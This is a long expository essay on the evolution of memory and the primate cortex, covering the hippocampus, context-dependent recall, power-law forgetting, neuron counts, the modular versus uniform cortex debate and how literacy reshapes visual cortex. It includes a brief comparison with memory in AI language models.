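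Murray, Wise and Graham (2017) argue in *Representational specializations of the hippocampus in phylogenetic perspective* that early vertebrates, more than 520 million years ago, already navigated with a counterpart of the hippocampus that held map-like memories of sights and smells. Goldfish can reach a remembered place in a maze from a new starting point, but they do much worse after researchers remove this structure. Turtles with similar damage can relearn the way to a feeding platform, apparently by matching what they see to a remembered view, but they do poorly when they start from somewhere new.

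In an experiment on macaques, researchers hid food under one of several upturned flower pots in an open area, let a monkey find it, and later sent the monkey back. Intact monkeys usually remembered the right pot for 20 to 30 minutes. Monkeys without a hippocampus failed after 2 minutes, although the same kind of damage did not affect memory for places on a tray within arm's reach. Murray and colleagues infer that the monkey hippocampus specialises in large background scenes, which the ancestors of monkeys and apes used to choose distant places to feed.

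Evidence from people with brain damage challenges the standard view that one system in the medial temporal lobe serves conscious memory while other areas handle perception. In one test, people with damage mainly confined to the hippocampus looked at four pictures and had to pick the odd one out. They did badly with scenes but normally with faces, objects and colours. All four pictures stayed in view, so the task did not require them to remember any. People whose damage also included the nearby perirhinal cortex had trouble with faces and objects too.

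The animal experiments make a good case that navigation memory is old, but the human evidence is weaker. Murray and colleagues reject some earlier monkey results because the surgeons had accidentally damaged tissue next to the hippocampus. Studies of human patients may have the same problem, since disease and accidents can damage several neighboring brain areas at once. The count of seven memory systems also depends on how finely one divides them, and H.M.'s case alone could not show whether there are seven, four or ten.

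If the old navigation system now supports memories of a person's own life, that is an exaptation. This reuse is plausible because a journey is a series of places in a particular order, and remembering a day also requires order and setting. Rats with hippocampal damage can still tell familiar smells from new ones, but they struggle to continue a learned sequence of smells when two sequences share their middle items. The system has also changed since it first evolved, though neither the reuse nor the changes make human memory clumsy. *Phylogeny of Cortical‐Hippocampal Projections Reveals Selective Elimination of Input From Sensory Regions* describes large differences between species in how many stages of processing separate the senses from the hippocampal region.

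### Marcus's case against human memory

Marcus argues in *Kluge* that human memory is clumsy because of how people retrieve memories. A computer stores each item at an address and goes straight there to retrieve it. Marcus calls this "postal-code memory". People have no such addresses and instead retrieve memories through cues, such as a question or a smell, and through the context they are in.

Marcus thinks memory's problems start when a cue matches more than one memory. After you change a password, the old one may keep coming to mind, because the same login page is a cue for both. Psychologists call this interference. Parts of different memories can also combine. If a friend came to all your parties except one, you may remember her at that one too. Current thoughts also act as cues, which can bias recall. Someone who suspects that a colleague is lazy will more easily remember the days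 when the colleague left early.

A designer, Marcus concludes, would have used addresses. He thinks evolution never found that solution because human memory was stuck at a local optimum.

### The divers and their word lists

*Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (Godden and Baddeley, 1975) is the textbook demonstration that context affects recall. Sixteen divers near Oban, Scotland, listened to lists of 36 unrelated words, hearing each list twice, either on the shore or about 20 feet underwater. Four minutes later, they wrote down as many words as they could, either in the same environment or in the other one. Every diver went through all four combinations, usually about a day apart.

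| Learned | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 13.5 words | 8.6 words |
| Underwater | 8.4 words | 11.4 words |

The divers recalled about 12.5 words on average when the environment stayed the same and 8.5 when it changed. Distraction from getting in or out of the water probably did not explain the difference. Godden and Baddeley tested this in a second experiment, in which volunteers learned and recalled words on land but on one of two occasions had to swim and dive in between. They remembered 8.7 words with the dive and 8.4 without it.

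The first published replication attempt came 46 years later, in Murre's *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (2021). It tested 16 divers in Amsterdam and found no benefit from staying in the same environment. The divers even recalled words they had learned underwater better on land. A reanalysis reported in Murre's *Addendum* (2022) found that the combination of environments made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017), but the pattern still differed from Godden and Baddeley's. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt in its entry for the study, *Context‐Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*.

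Murre used a heated indoor pool 180 centimetres deep, which differs less from dry land than the cold sea does. His divers did all four tests in about an hour and a half, so the earlier lists may have interfered with the later ones. A television crew was also filming them.

Results from other studies also conflict. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020) found that people recalled more when they stayed in the same virtual world, underwater or on Mars, especially items that seemed relevant to that world. But in *Context dependent memory in two learning environments*, which compared a tutorial room with an operating theatre, the 14 participants averaged 13.0 in the same place and 13.5 in a different one.

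Murre estimates that the effect is usually about a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a person tested where they learned the material would outscore one tested elsewhere about 57 percent of the time. For the famous original experiment, Murre estimates an effect of no less than 2.7 standard deviations. So context probably influences recall, as Marcus's argument requires, but that experiment makes the problem look much worse than it usually is.

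### Forgetting what is unlikely to be needed

A poor memory for old information may be a sensible way to manage a large store. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, point out that no system can keep an unlimited number of items instantly available. The best it can do is to make the items most likely to be useful the easiest to reach. They assume that a search considers memories in order of the probability p that each one is needed, and stops when

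pG < C

where G is the gain from finding the right memory and C is the cost of considering one more. If G is 100 and C is 1, the search should ignore any memory with less than a 1 percent chance of being useful.

To see how that chance changes with time, Anderson and Schooler counted words in two years of *New York Times* headlines. A reader who meets a name in a headline has to remember who that person is. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear that day, and the odds followed a simple formula:

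odds = 0.142 × d^−0.73

Here d is the number of days since the word last appeared, and the odds are the probability that it appears today divided by the probability that it does not.

| Days since last appearance | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

With the costs above, it stops being worthwhile to search for a name after about 38 days without a mention.

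This is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in the delay multiplies the odds by the same amount, here about 0.19. Human forgetting has a similar shape. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. Anderson and Schooler fit his results with

savings = 47.56 × T^−0.126

where T is the delay in hours and the savings are a percentage. The formula gives 47.6 percent after 1 hour, 35.6 percent after 10 hours and 26.6 percent after 100 hours. If memory instead lost a fixed fraction every hour, like a radioactive substance, the same drop over the first nine hours would leave only about 2 percent by hour 100.

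The two curves have the same shape, but the headline odds fall much faster than memory does. Anderson and Schooler's theory allows for this difference, which makes the theory harder to refute. The match in shape could also be a coincidence, as they acknowledge, because many things roughly follow power laws.

The effect of spacing is harder to dismiss as chance. Suppose one name appears in the headlines twice in a week and another appears twice, a month apart, and then neither appears for two months. The first name probably belonged to a story that is now over, so the second is more likely to return. Soon after the last mention, the first is more likely to return. Anderson and Schooler found this pattern in the headlines, in speech to children and in the senders of Anderson's own e-mail. People who study something twice show the same pattern, doing better with closely spaced sessions if the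 test comes soon and with widely spaced ones if it comes late.

Three quite different sources gave similar results, so the pattern may be a general feature of how information recurs. It may therefore have held for human ancestors, who talked to children but did not read newspapers. If so, forgetting looks less like a defect and more like the result of a reasonable estimate of what a person will need.

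This does not fully answer Marcus, because a memory system could have addresses and still put the items most likely to be needed first. Search engines do something similar when they store exact copies of pages at known locations and rank them by how well they match a query. Anderson and Schooler explain why old memories become hard to reach, but not why one memory gets mixed up with another.

In *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026), the economist Jason Collins objects more broadly that Marcus moves too quickly from "this produces errors" to "this is a kluge". An error might instead come from a trade-off, from a strategy that usually works, or from a modern environment that the strategy does not suit. Collins complains that Marcus compares human memory with perfect storage without considering how much space such storage needs or how long it takes to search. He also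 notes that Marcus rarely traces the evolutionary path that supposedly led to a flaw.

Collins is right that the comparison is incomplete. To show that human memory is a hack, someone would have to describe a postal-code memory made of neurons and estimate how much tissue and energy it would need. Marcus has a plausible candidate for a hack, particularly where memories blend without warning, but he hasn't shown that the brain could have had anything better.

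### How AI systems remember

Engineers have no evolutionary history to work around, and their computers can already find data by its address. Even so, large language models rely heavily on cues to retrieve information. Training stores that information in a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to text. A fact has no address there and is usually spread over many weights, which also help to store other facts. The model retrieves it in response to the wording of a prompt. It can therefore give one fact in place of a similar one, or fill a gap with plausible but made-up information, called a hallucination.

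Collins asks whether some hallucination, like some human forgetting, is an unavoidable result of learning. A network that only memorises its examples will do badly on new ones. He cites a 1993 study by Jeffrey Elman, in which a small network learned grammatical relationships better when its memory started short and grew. This suggests that limited memory can help a learner, but one small network is weak evidence about today's far larger models.

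A model also has a context window, the text it can work with at one time. The computer stores this text exactly, but the model finds the relevant parts through attention, which scores how well each part matches a cue. Suppose three items score 4, 1 and 1. Attention raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the best match gets 91 percent of the weight. If a similar but wrong item with a score of 3.5 is added, the right item's share falls to 59 percent. This is much the same kind of interference as with the old password, although real models run many such comparisons at once and can often recover. Engineers chose this method freely, so retrieval by cue can't be just an accident of animal evolution.

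Many systems add an external store, such as a database or a folder of notes. This comes closest to what Marcus wanted, because the store returns an exact copy. The system still has to find the right entry, often by searching for text that resembles the question, and it may fetch the wrong one.

AI systems are weakest at lasting learning. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, so it resembles H.M. in some ways. It has knowledge from before a certain date and can follow the current conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless a program saves notes for it. Unlike H.M., who got better at mirror drawing with practice, a model with fixed weights can reread its notes on a task, but practising the task doesn't change the weights.

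Developers can update the weights with further training, but because the same weights serve many purposes, new training may damage old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples in with the new ones is one remedy, but it makes training more expensive. If Squire's account is right, the brain may reduce the problem by holding a new memory in the medial temporal lobe while the neocortex changes slowly. An AGI that had to learn a job over several months would need some way to retain new knowledge without losing what it already knew, though it would not need a hippocampus to do this.

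## The human cortex and its primate inheritance

The neocortex, where H.M.'s older memories apparently survived, is the part of the brain that people most often credit with human intelligence. It and some older tissue, such as the hippocampus, form the cerebral cortex, which makes up about 82 percent of a human brain's weight. A chimpanzee's brain has the same main parts but weighs about 400 grams, compared with roughly 1,500 for a human's.

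An engineer would want to know whether the human cortex contains machinery that other primates lack, or only more of the same. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the cortex is a set of many parts that evolved for separate jobs or one learning circuit repeated many times.

### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks included the figure of 100 billion neurons for the human brain. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recounts that in 2007 she and a colleague asked senior researchers where the number came from, and none could name a source.

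The two had already developed a quick way to count brain cells, called the isotropic fractionator. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the method. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, then count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. To identify the neurons, they stain for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of nearly all neurons but not of other cells. If a billionth of the liquid held 171 nuclei, 86 of them with NeuN, the brain would have 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) reported those totals as the average for adult men.

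The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. According to the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, it comes from only four brains. Estimates from other methods vary widely. Herculano-Houzel notes that a 1988 compilation came to about 85 billion, but that two newer estimates for the cortex and the cerebellum would push the total above 120 billion. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) calls the soup method validated. The mathematician Alain Goriely is less convinced, and in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) he asks whether anyone really knows the number.

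### The primate rule

Brain weight alone is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion. Rodents with more neurons also have larger neurons, so their brain weight increases faster than their neuron count. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues found in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (2007) that primate brains grow roughly in proportion to their number of neurons.

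For two species in the same group, the rule is

M₂ / M₁ = (N₂ / N₁)^b

where M is the weight of the brain and N its number of neurons. The exponent b is 1.056 for primates and 1.55 for rodents. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a primate brain about 11 times as heavy and a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy.

In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) lists an 87.3-gram brain with 6.38 billion neurons for the macaque, a common laboratory monkey, and a 1,509-gram brain for humans. The human brain is 17.3 times as heavy, so it should have about 14.9 times as many neurons under the primate rule (17.3^(1/1.056)), but only about 6.3 times as many under the rodent rule (17.3^(1/1.55)).

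| Brain | Weight | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque, from counts | 87 g | 6.4 billion |
| Macaque brain grown to human size by the rodent rule | 1,509 g | 40 billion |
| Macaque brain grown to human size by the primate rule | 1,509 g | 95 billion |
| Human, from counts | 1,509 g | 86 billion |

The number of neurons in the human brain is within 10 percent of the number predicted from other primates. Herculano-Houzel predicted 93 billion by fitting a line through several primate species. She left humans out of the fit, so comparing them with the prediction was a fair test.

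The fit is worse for the cortex alone. The rule predicts 25 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human size, but the count was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, though the shortfall is about a third. The slice-based estimates of 21 to 26 billion would fit much better, so the result depends on which count is right. Neither count is evidence that humans have more cortical neurons than expected for a primate with a brain this large.

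This evidence comes close to the comparison needed to test for a hack, because rodent and primate brains are built from similar cells. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species and proposed that early mammal brains scaled much as rodent brains do now, and that primates later diverged. Primates evidently evolved a more compact arrangement, although larger neurons may also do more work.

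Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that as a primate cortex gains neurons, a smaller share of them send fibres over long distances. When the number of neurons increases tenfold, the number with long-distance fibres increases only about sevenfold. Most connections are therefore local, which saves space but may leave distant areas dependent on fewer direct links.

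### Do more neurons explain human intelligence?

Herculano-Houzel argues that the absolute number of neurons is a better guide to cognitive ability across species than brain size relative to body size, which an older explanation credited for human intelligence. By relative brain size, capuchins should outperform gorillas, but they don't. She warns that her argument gives no reason to expect people with larger brains to be smarter.

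Elephants complicated the argument. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel suspected that elephant brains followed something like the rodent rule, which would give an African elephant about 23 billion neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The rest of the brain had about 6 billion, compared with about 17 billion in humans.

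The argument now relies mainly on the number of neurons in the cortex. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 16 billion cortical neurons for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. Whales are harder to reconcile with this argument than elephants are. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons. Researchers used different methods for whales and humans, but if the whale estimate is roughly right, the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation.

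### Changes beyond size

The human cortex could follow the primate rule and still have a different layout. Differences are most likely in the association areas, which combine information from several senses or relate it to memories and plans. Researchers have long argued about one of these areas, the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that suggest a large human expansion, with the prefrontal cortex making up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 9 percent in marmosets.

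These results conflict less than they seem to, probably because the researchers drew the region's boundary in different places. The less likely alternative is that 30 percent of the cortex holds only 8 percent of its neurons, which would make neurons about five times as sparse there as elsewhere. *A Brain for Speech* offers a reasonable compromise, concluding that in primates the prefrontal cortex grows together with association areas further back, while areas for basic sensing and movement change less. If so, people have a lot of association cortex because they have a very large primate brain.

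Finer anatomy shows some differences too. Semendeferi et al. (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, compared humans with apes in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, and in areas for movement, touch and sight. The frontal pole differed significantly between humans and apes. Combined with earlier findings, this suggested that minicolumns, which are narrow vertical strings of neurons, became wider and more numerous during human evolution, and that the space for connections between cells increased.

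New cell types are harder to find. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a March 2026 review, notes that almost all the brain structures and cell types in mice also occur in primates. Von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that once seemed unique to humans and great apes, also occur in whales and elephants.

In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (2023), Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues sorted more than half a million cell nuclei by which genes were active in them. The nuclei came from one association area in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. With few exceptions, the same cell types appeared in all five species. A few hundred genes had a pattern of activity specific to humans, and some of them affect synapses, the connections between neurons. The study covered only one area in adults,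 so it can't rule out larger differences elsewhere or earlier in life.

Changes in gene regulation could account for some of these patterns. Some stretches of DNA stayed almost the same through most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in the human lineage. Many contain no genes but seem to act as switches that control when and where nearby genes are active. A small change to such a switch can alter how long cells divide or how many synapses they form without adding a new part.

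So far, this evidence suggests that evolution mainly enlarged and adjusted the primate cortex, as one would expect from path dependence. But even a modest change in wiring may have large effects on what a brain can learn.

### The case for many specialised parts

Matthew Glasser and colleagues produced one of the most detailed maps of the cortex in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (2016). They used brain scans of 210 healthy young adults and looked for places where several properties changed sharply together, such as the thickness of the cortex, its activity during tasks and its connections to other regions. They found 180 areas in each hemisphere, including 97 that earlier maps had not described.

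The areas lie in much the same places in different people, which suggests that the cortex does not start as a blank sheet. But an area with a clear border need not be a module, a part specialised for one job and at least partly separable from the rest. It may contribute to many tasks, each of which may also need many other areas.

Brain injuries offer better evidence that different parts of the cortex do different jobs. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces but can still name objects, and others lose fluent speech but still understand much of what they hear. The textbook case is Louis Victor Leborgne, a nineteenth-century French patient who could say little more than "tan". After he died, the surgeon Paul Broca found damage in the part of the left frontal lobe now called Broca's area, which many people came to regard as the brain's speech centre.

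Elimari and Lafargue (2020), in *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, explain why the case is weaker than it looks. When researchers compared Leborgne's injury with a modern atlas of nerve fibres, they found damage to more than half of each of three tracts that connect Broca's area to other regions. Some other patients have lost fluent speech without damage to Broca's area, and others have kept their speech despite damage there. Losing one ability while keeping others shows that the brain divides up its work, but the lost ability may depend on a network rather than on the spot where the injury is most obvious.

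Recovery from brain damage raises a similar problem. Elimari and Lafargue describe a man who had his left hemisphere removed at the age of five and had above-average language at 26. Adults can recover too, especially from slow-growing tumours. After surgery for one such type, 93 percent of patients had no functional impairment within a year. By contrast, more than 70 percent of stroke patients still had impairments up to 11 years later. The comparison is not entirely fair, since surgeons can test a patient's abilities during an operation and avoid vital tissue, while a stroke can damage any part of the brain. Still, a slow tumour seems to give the brain time to reorganise.

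This does not make all cortex interchangeable. According to Elimari and Lafargue, recovery usually draws on tissue next to the injury, the undamaged part of the same network, or the matching area in the other hemisphere.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue, more ambitiously, that the mind contains many programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. A program needn't occupy a single patch of cortex, so Leborgne's damaged tracts aren't evidence against their theory.

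Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argues that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". For example, a learner that sees 2, 4 and 8 will predict 16 next if it assumes that the numbers double, but 14 if it assumes that the gaps between them grow by 2 each time. Both rules fit the data, so the learner needs a prior assumption, or inductive bias, to choose between them, and any such bias will mislead it in some cases. Tooby concludes that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists, and that brains instead combine many specialised programs whose strengths partly make up for one another's weaknesses.

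The premise is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. No learner can do well on every imaginable problem, but a brain only has to deal with problems from the real world, which have a lot in common. Objects tend to persist, nearby points in a scene tend to look alike, and causes come before effects. A single learner that assumes regularities like these might do well across a very wide range of tasks. Tooby would have to show that human tasks differ too much for one such learner to handle them.

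Studies of small nervous systems also count against separate modules. In *Allocating structure to function*, Anderson and Finlay (2014) point out that dedicated circuits should be easiest to find in simple animals with few behaviours, yet researchers rarely found them there. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, one type of smell neuron can make the animal approach or avoid the same odour, depending on other chemical signals. A well-fed worm relies almost entirely on one type of sensory neuron to avoid the repellent octanol, but it uses three types after an hour without food.

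### The case for one repeated circuit

The American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made the best-known argument for a common cortical circuit. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. As an electrode went straight down through the layers, the neurons it passed mostly responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body, but the responses could change abruptly when it moved sideways. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cells that work together.

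In 1978 Mountcastle extended this idea to the whole neocortex, proposing that every column performs basically the same operation and that an area sees, hears or controls movement because of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. An influential 1980 study seemed to support him by finding about 147,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex in various mammals. Herculano-Houzel later found that this number varies at least threefold among primates. The columns are therefore less uniform than Mountcastle's supporters hoped, though circuits with different numbers of cells could still work the same way.

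Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested what would happen if a cortical area received input from the wrong sense. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed some of the usual targets of fibres from the eye and cut the pathway carrying signals from the ear to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus. Because the auditory thalamus was still connected to the auditory cortex, the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes.

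Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that many neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, about as selectively as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neurons with similar preferences formed clusters, as they do in visual cortex, but the map of angles was less orderly. The sideways connections in the rewired area were patchier and more regularly spaced than in normal auditory cortex, but less so than in visual cortex.

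In a companion study, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use this input. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to collect a reward in one place after a light and in another after a sound. Then they showed a light where only the rewired side could detect it. The ferrets usually went where they had learned to go after a light, so they apparently treated the signal as something seen rather than heard. They could also tell striped patterns apart, though they needed coarser stripes than with their normal pathway.

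In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, the AI writer Jacob Cannell gives considerable weight to the ferret evidence. He also cites blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They process the clicks mainly in areas that sighted people use for vision. Humans did not evolve an echolocation module, so these areas must have taken on the task through learning.

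Cannell's other argument is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Suppose the brain has 100 trillion synapses. Picking one target out of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a full list would need about 3.6 quadrillion bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, so the list would be roughly 600,000 times too long to fit.

The genome can still contain rules that build the same structure many times, as it does for the kidney. So Cannell's argument rules out an inherited list of connections but not inherited modules, since 6 billion bits would be enough to specify a lot of specialised machinery. He accepts that cortical areas appear in the same places from person to person, and that this seems to favour his opponents.

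The ferret experiment is also limited as evidence, because sight and hearing both require a brain to find patterns in signals from an orderly sheet of receptors, so a circuit that suits one may suit the other. The experiment doesn't show that auditory cortex could learn to plan or talk.

### Common circuit, inherited settings

The two sides address slightly different questions. Glasser's map and the patients with injuries show how an adult cortex divides its work, while the ferret experiments show that inputs can change how part of the cortex develops. Specialised areas could result largely from learning, much as artificial networks can develop specialised parts that nobody designed.

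The same specialisations may arise in the same places because people inherit a common circuit along with settings that differ from area to area. Genes guide fibres from the eye to one part of the thalamus, and others from there to the back of the cortex, so in nearly everyone that region learns to process visual information. Its connections to other areas affect how it can use that information. Sensory areas also mature earlier than prefrontal areas, which can give the prefrontal areas more stable signals to learn from.

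An experiment on mouse embryos supports the inherited part of this account. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove increased the amount of a signalling molecule that the front of the developing cortex normally produces, and the boundaries between areas moved towards the back. When they added a second source of the molecule at the back, some mice grew a partial extra copy of the area that receives touch from the whiskers. So chemical signals lay out at least a rough plan of the cortex, and the ferret results show that later input can change what grows there.

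Reading fits the same account. Most readers use nearly the same patch of visual cortex for letters, although writing is too recent for a reading module to have evolved.

Anderson and Finlay explain why natural selection might favour this arrangement. If a mutation gives an animal a new type of sensory receptor, a brain with fixed circuits would need further mutations at every later stage of processing to use the new signal. A brain that adjusts to its inputs can start using it within one lifetime. On this view, learning partly solves the problem of evolving without foresight. It makes the local optimum in the earlier example of the signal and its receptor easier to escape, because one half of the pair can adapt without a second mutation.

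### How many parts would an engineer need?

If Tooby is right, an engineer has to build many specialised programs and a way to decide which should be active, since a program that helps in one situation can do harm in another. Tooby recalls climbing halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety. Programs that store information in different forms would also need translators. With 180 programs there would be 16,110 possible pairs, though many might never need to exchange anything.

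Cannell's list is much shorter. He expects the engineer to build a general learning system, a reward system, a rough overall architecture and a small library of simple innate circuits, then supply experience. His account still divides the brain into six main subsystems, including the neocortex, basal ganglia and hippocampus, so it reduces the number of parts far more within the cortex than across the whole brain.

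If the cortex combines a common circuit with inherited settings, the number of areas is a poor estimate of the work needed to build an artificial equivalent. An engineer might build one circuit and reuse it for all 180 areas, but could still have to find the right connections, inputs and training schedule for each copy. Some of those settings may be easy to replace. Newborn babies, for example, tend to look towards face-like patterns, which gives the developing cortex plenty of faces to learn from. Engineers can get a similar result in a vision system by putting more faces in the training data.

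## Reading: a recent skill on old cortex

People invented writing about 5,000 years ago, or roughly 200 generations, and few people could read until the past few centuries. That is too little time for a reading circuit to have evolved. Yet Dehaene (2013) reports in *Inside the Letterbox* that readers of Japanese, Hebrew, English and Italian use very similar brain networks, including the same small region of visual cortex. Reading is therefore a good test of what old cortex can do in a task it did not evolve for.

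### The visual word form area

Neuroscientists call this region the visual word form area. It lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, and in literate adults it responds more strongly to written words than to other images. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) reviews the evidence that reading depends on it. Electrically stimulating the area during epilepsy treatment disrupts patients' reading but not their ability to name objects or faces. People with damage there may have to read one letter at a time.

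The area's position varies more between people than its name suggests. In scans of 19 people, any given point in this part of the cortex responded more strongly to letters and numbers than to other images in at most about half of the participants.

*Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (Dehaene and Cohen, 2007) proposed that a new cultural skill takes over cortex that evolved for a similar purpose. On this view, children learn to read by retraining part of the system that recognises objects and faces. The hypothesis explains why the area used for reading is in much the same place in all readers, and it implies that recognition of objects and faces might suffer as reading improves.

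Several features of this part of the cortex suit it to reading. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, notes that it favours the centre of the visual field, where people see fine detail. It also lies along a pathway that becomes better at recognising things despite changes in appearance, which helps readers recognise a letter in many sizes and fonts. Finally, it has fairly direct connections to language areas.

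Ghuman and colleagues think the connections matter most. In five-year-olds who could not yet read, the future word area already had stronger links to several language regions than the neighbouring face area did. The word area also responds when blind people read braille, and it responded to an artificial script made of pictures of houses after sighted volunteers learned to read it. Neither script looks like ordinary print, but readers have to connect all three to sounds and meanings.

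These links may have evolved for naming objects and for matching lip movements to speech. One stroke patient with damage on the left side of the brain had trouble reading and lip-reading but could recognise faces. Another, with damage on the right, could lip-read but could not recognise faces. Two patients provide only weak evidence, and researchers have barely tested whether the word area itself distinguishes mouth shapes.

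### What happens when adults learn to read

Most early brain studies of literacy compared illiterate people with people who had gone to school, so they could not separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) addressed this by including people who had learned to read as adults. They scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults: 10 who were illiterate, 22 who had learned to read late without going to school as children, and 31 who had learned at school. Eleven of the schooled readers had a similar social and economic background to the illiterate group.

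In one part of the study, participants watched for a star among pictures of faces, houses, tools, checkerboards and strings of letters. The task required no reading, but the word area responded more strongly to letters in better readers. Reading performance accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in this response among participants. Most of the increase came between the illiterate group and the late learners, and the response then levelled off. So adults can develop a word area too, even if they never become fast readers.

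Literacy also changed how the brain responded to speech. In an area just behind the main auditory cortex, the response to spoken sentences was about twice as strong in literate participants as in illiterate ones. Dehaene and colleagues think this may reflect readers' practice in picking out individual speech sounds.

The results for faces were less clear. The word area responded less to faces in schooled readers than in illiterate people from similar backgrounds (p = 0.003, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand). But across all 63 participants, the response did not decline by a statistically significant amount as reading improved (p = 0.09). The spots that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected, and the response fell only in the cortex further out. The fall was clearest in people who had learned to read as children. Dehaene and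 colleagues called the competition modest.

A larger study in India did not find this competition. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. According to Research Matters' *Learning to read has added benefits to the brain, study finds*, about 90 people from two villages near Lucknow took part, and the illiterate participants took a six-month course in reading Hindi. Literacy did not reduce the response to faces or houses. It made the patterns of activity for text and faces more alike, as one would expect if the brain uses some of the same circuits for both.

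In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned the same ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year of school, instead of comparing different adults. The patches that came to prefer words had previously responded weakly to tools, and they kept this response after the children learned to read. Reading seemed to stop face responses from spreading further in the left hemisphere but did not displace existing ones. The sample was small, but the result led the team to revise Dehaene's recycling hypothesis. They now proposed that reading takes up cortex that is not yet strongly specialized.

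There is little sign that learning to read makes people worse at other visual tasks. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* describes a large study of children by Santi and colleagues, in which learning to read had no broad effect on tests of visual skills. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces*, a 2023 comparison of illiterate and literate adults, linked literacy to a larger difference in how well people recognise upright and upside-down faces. Psychologists usually take that difference as a sign that people are using the arrangement of the features, so the finding gives little reason to think that reading damages face recognition.

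### What monkeys and pigeons can do with letters

If reading recycles an older visual system, other primates should have some of the same abilities. In 2012 Jonathan Grainger and colleagues reported training six baboons to tell four-letter English words from other four-letter strings. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes the training, which used 7,832 non-words such as DMET. The baboons added words one at a time, and each learned between 81 and just over 300.

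The baboons also did better than chance on words they had never seen, so they had learned more than a list. English words share many letter combinations that are rare in random strings. An animal that notices them can guess that WEND is a word and ULKH is not, without knowing what either means or sounds like. The baboons made more mistakes with non-words that resembled real words, especially those made by swapping a word's two middle letters.

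This does not prove that baboons recognise letters. *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?* argues that they probably don't, and that a simple learning model given only the directions of small edges in the image can predict their choices. Pigeons also weaken the argument from baboons, because they can do the task without primate cortex. Four pigeons went through the same training, learned 26 to 58 words each, and did about as well as the baboons with new words.

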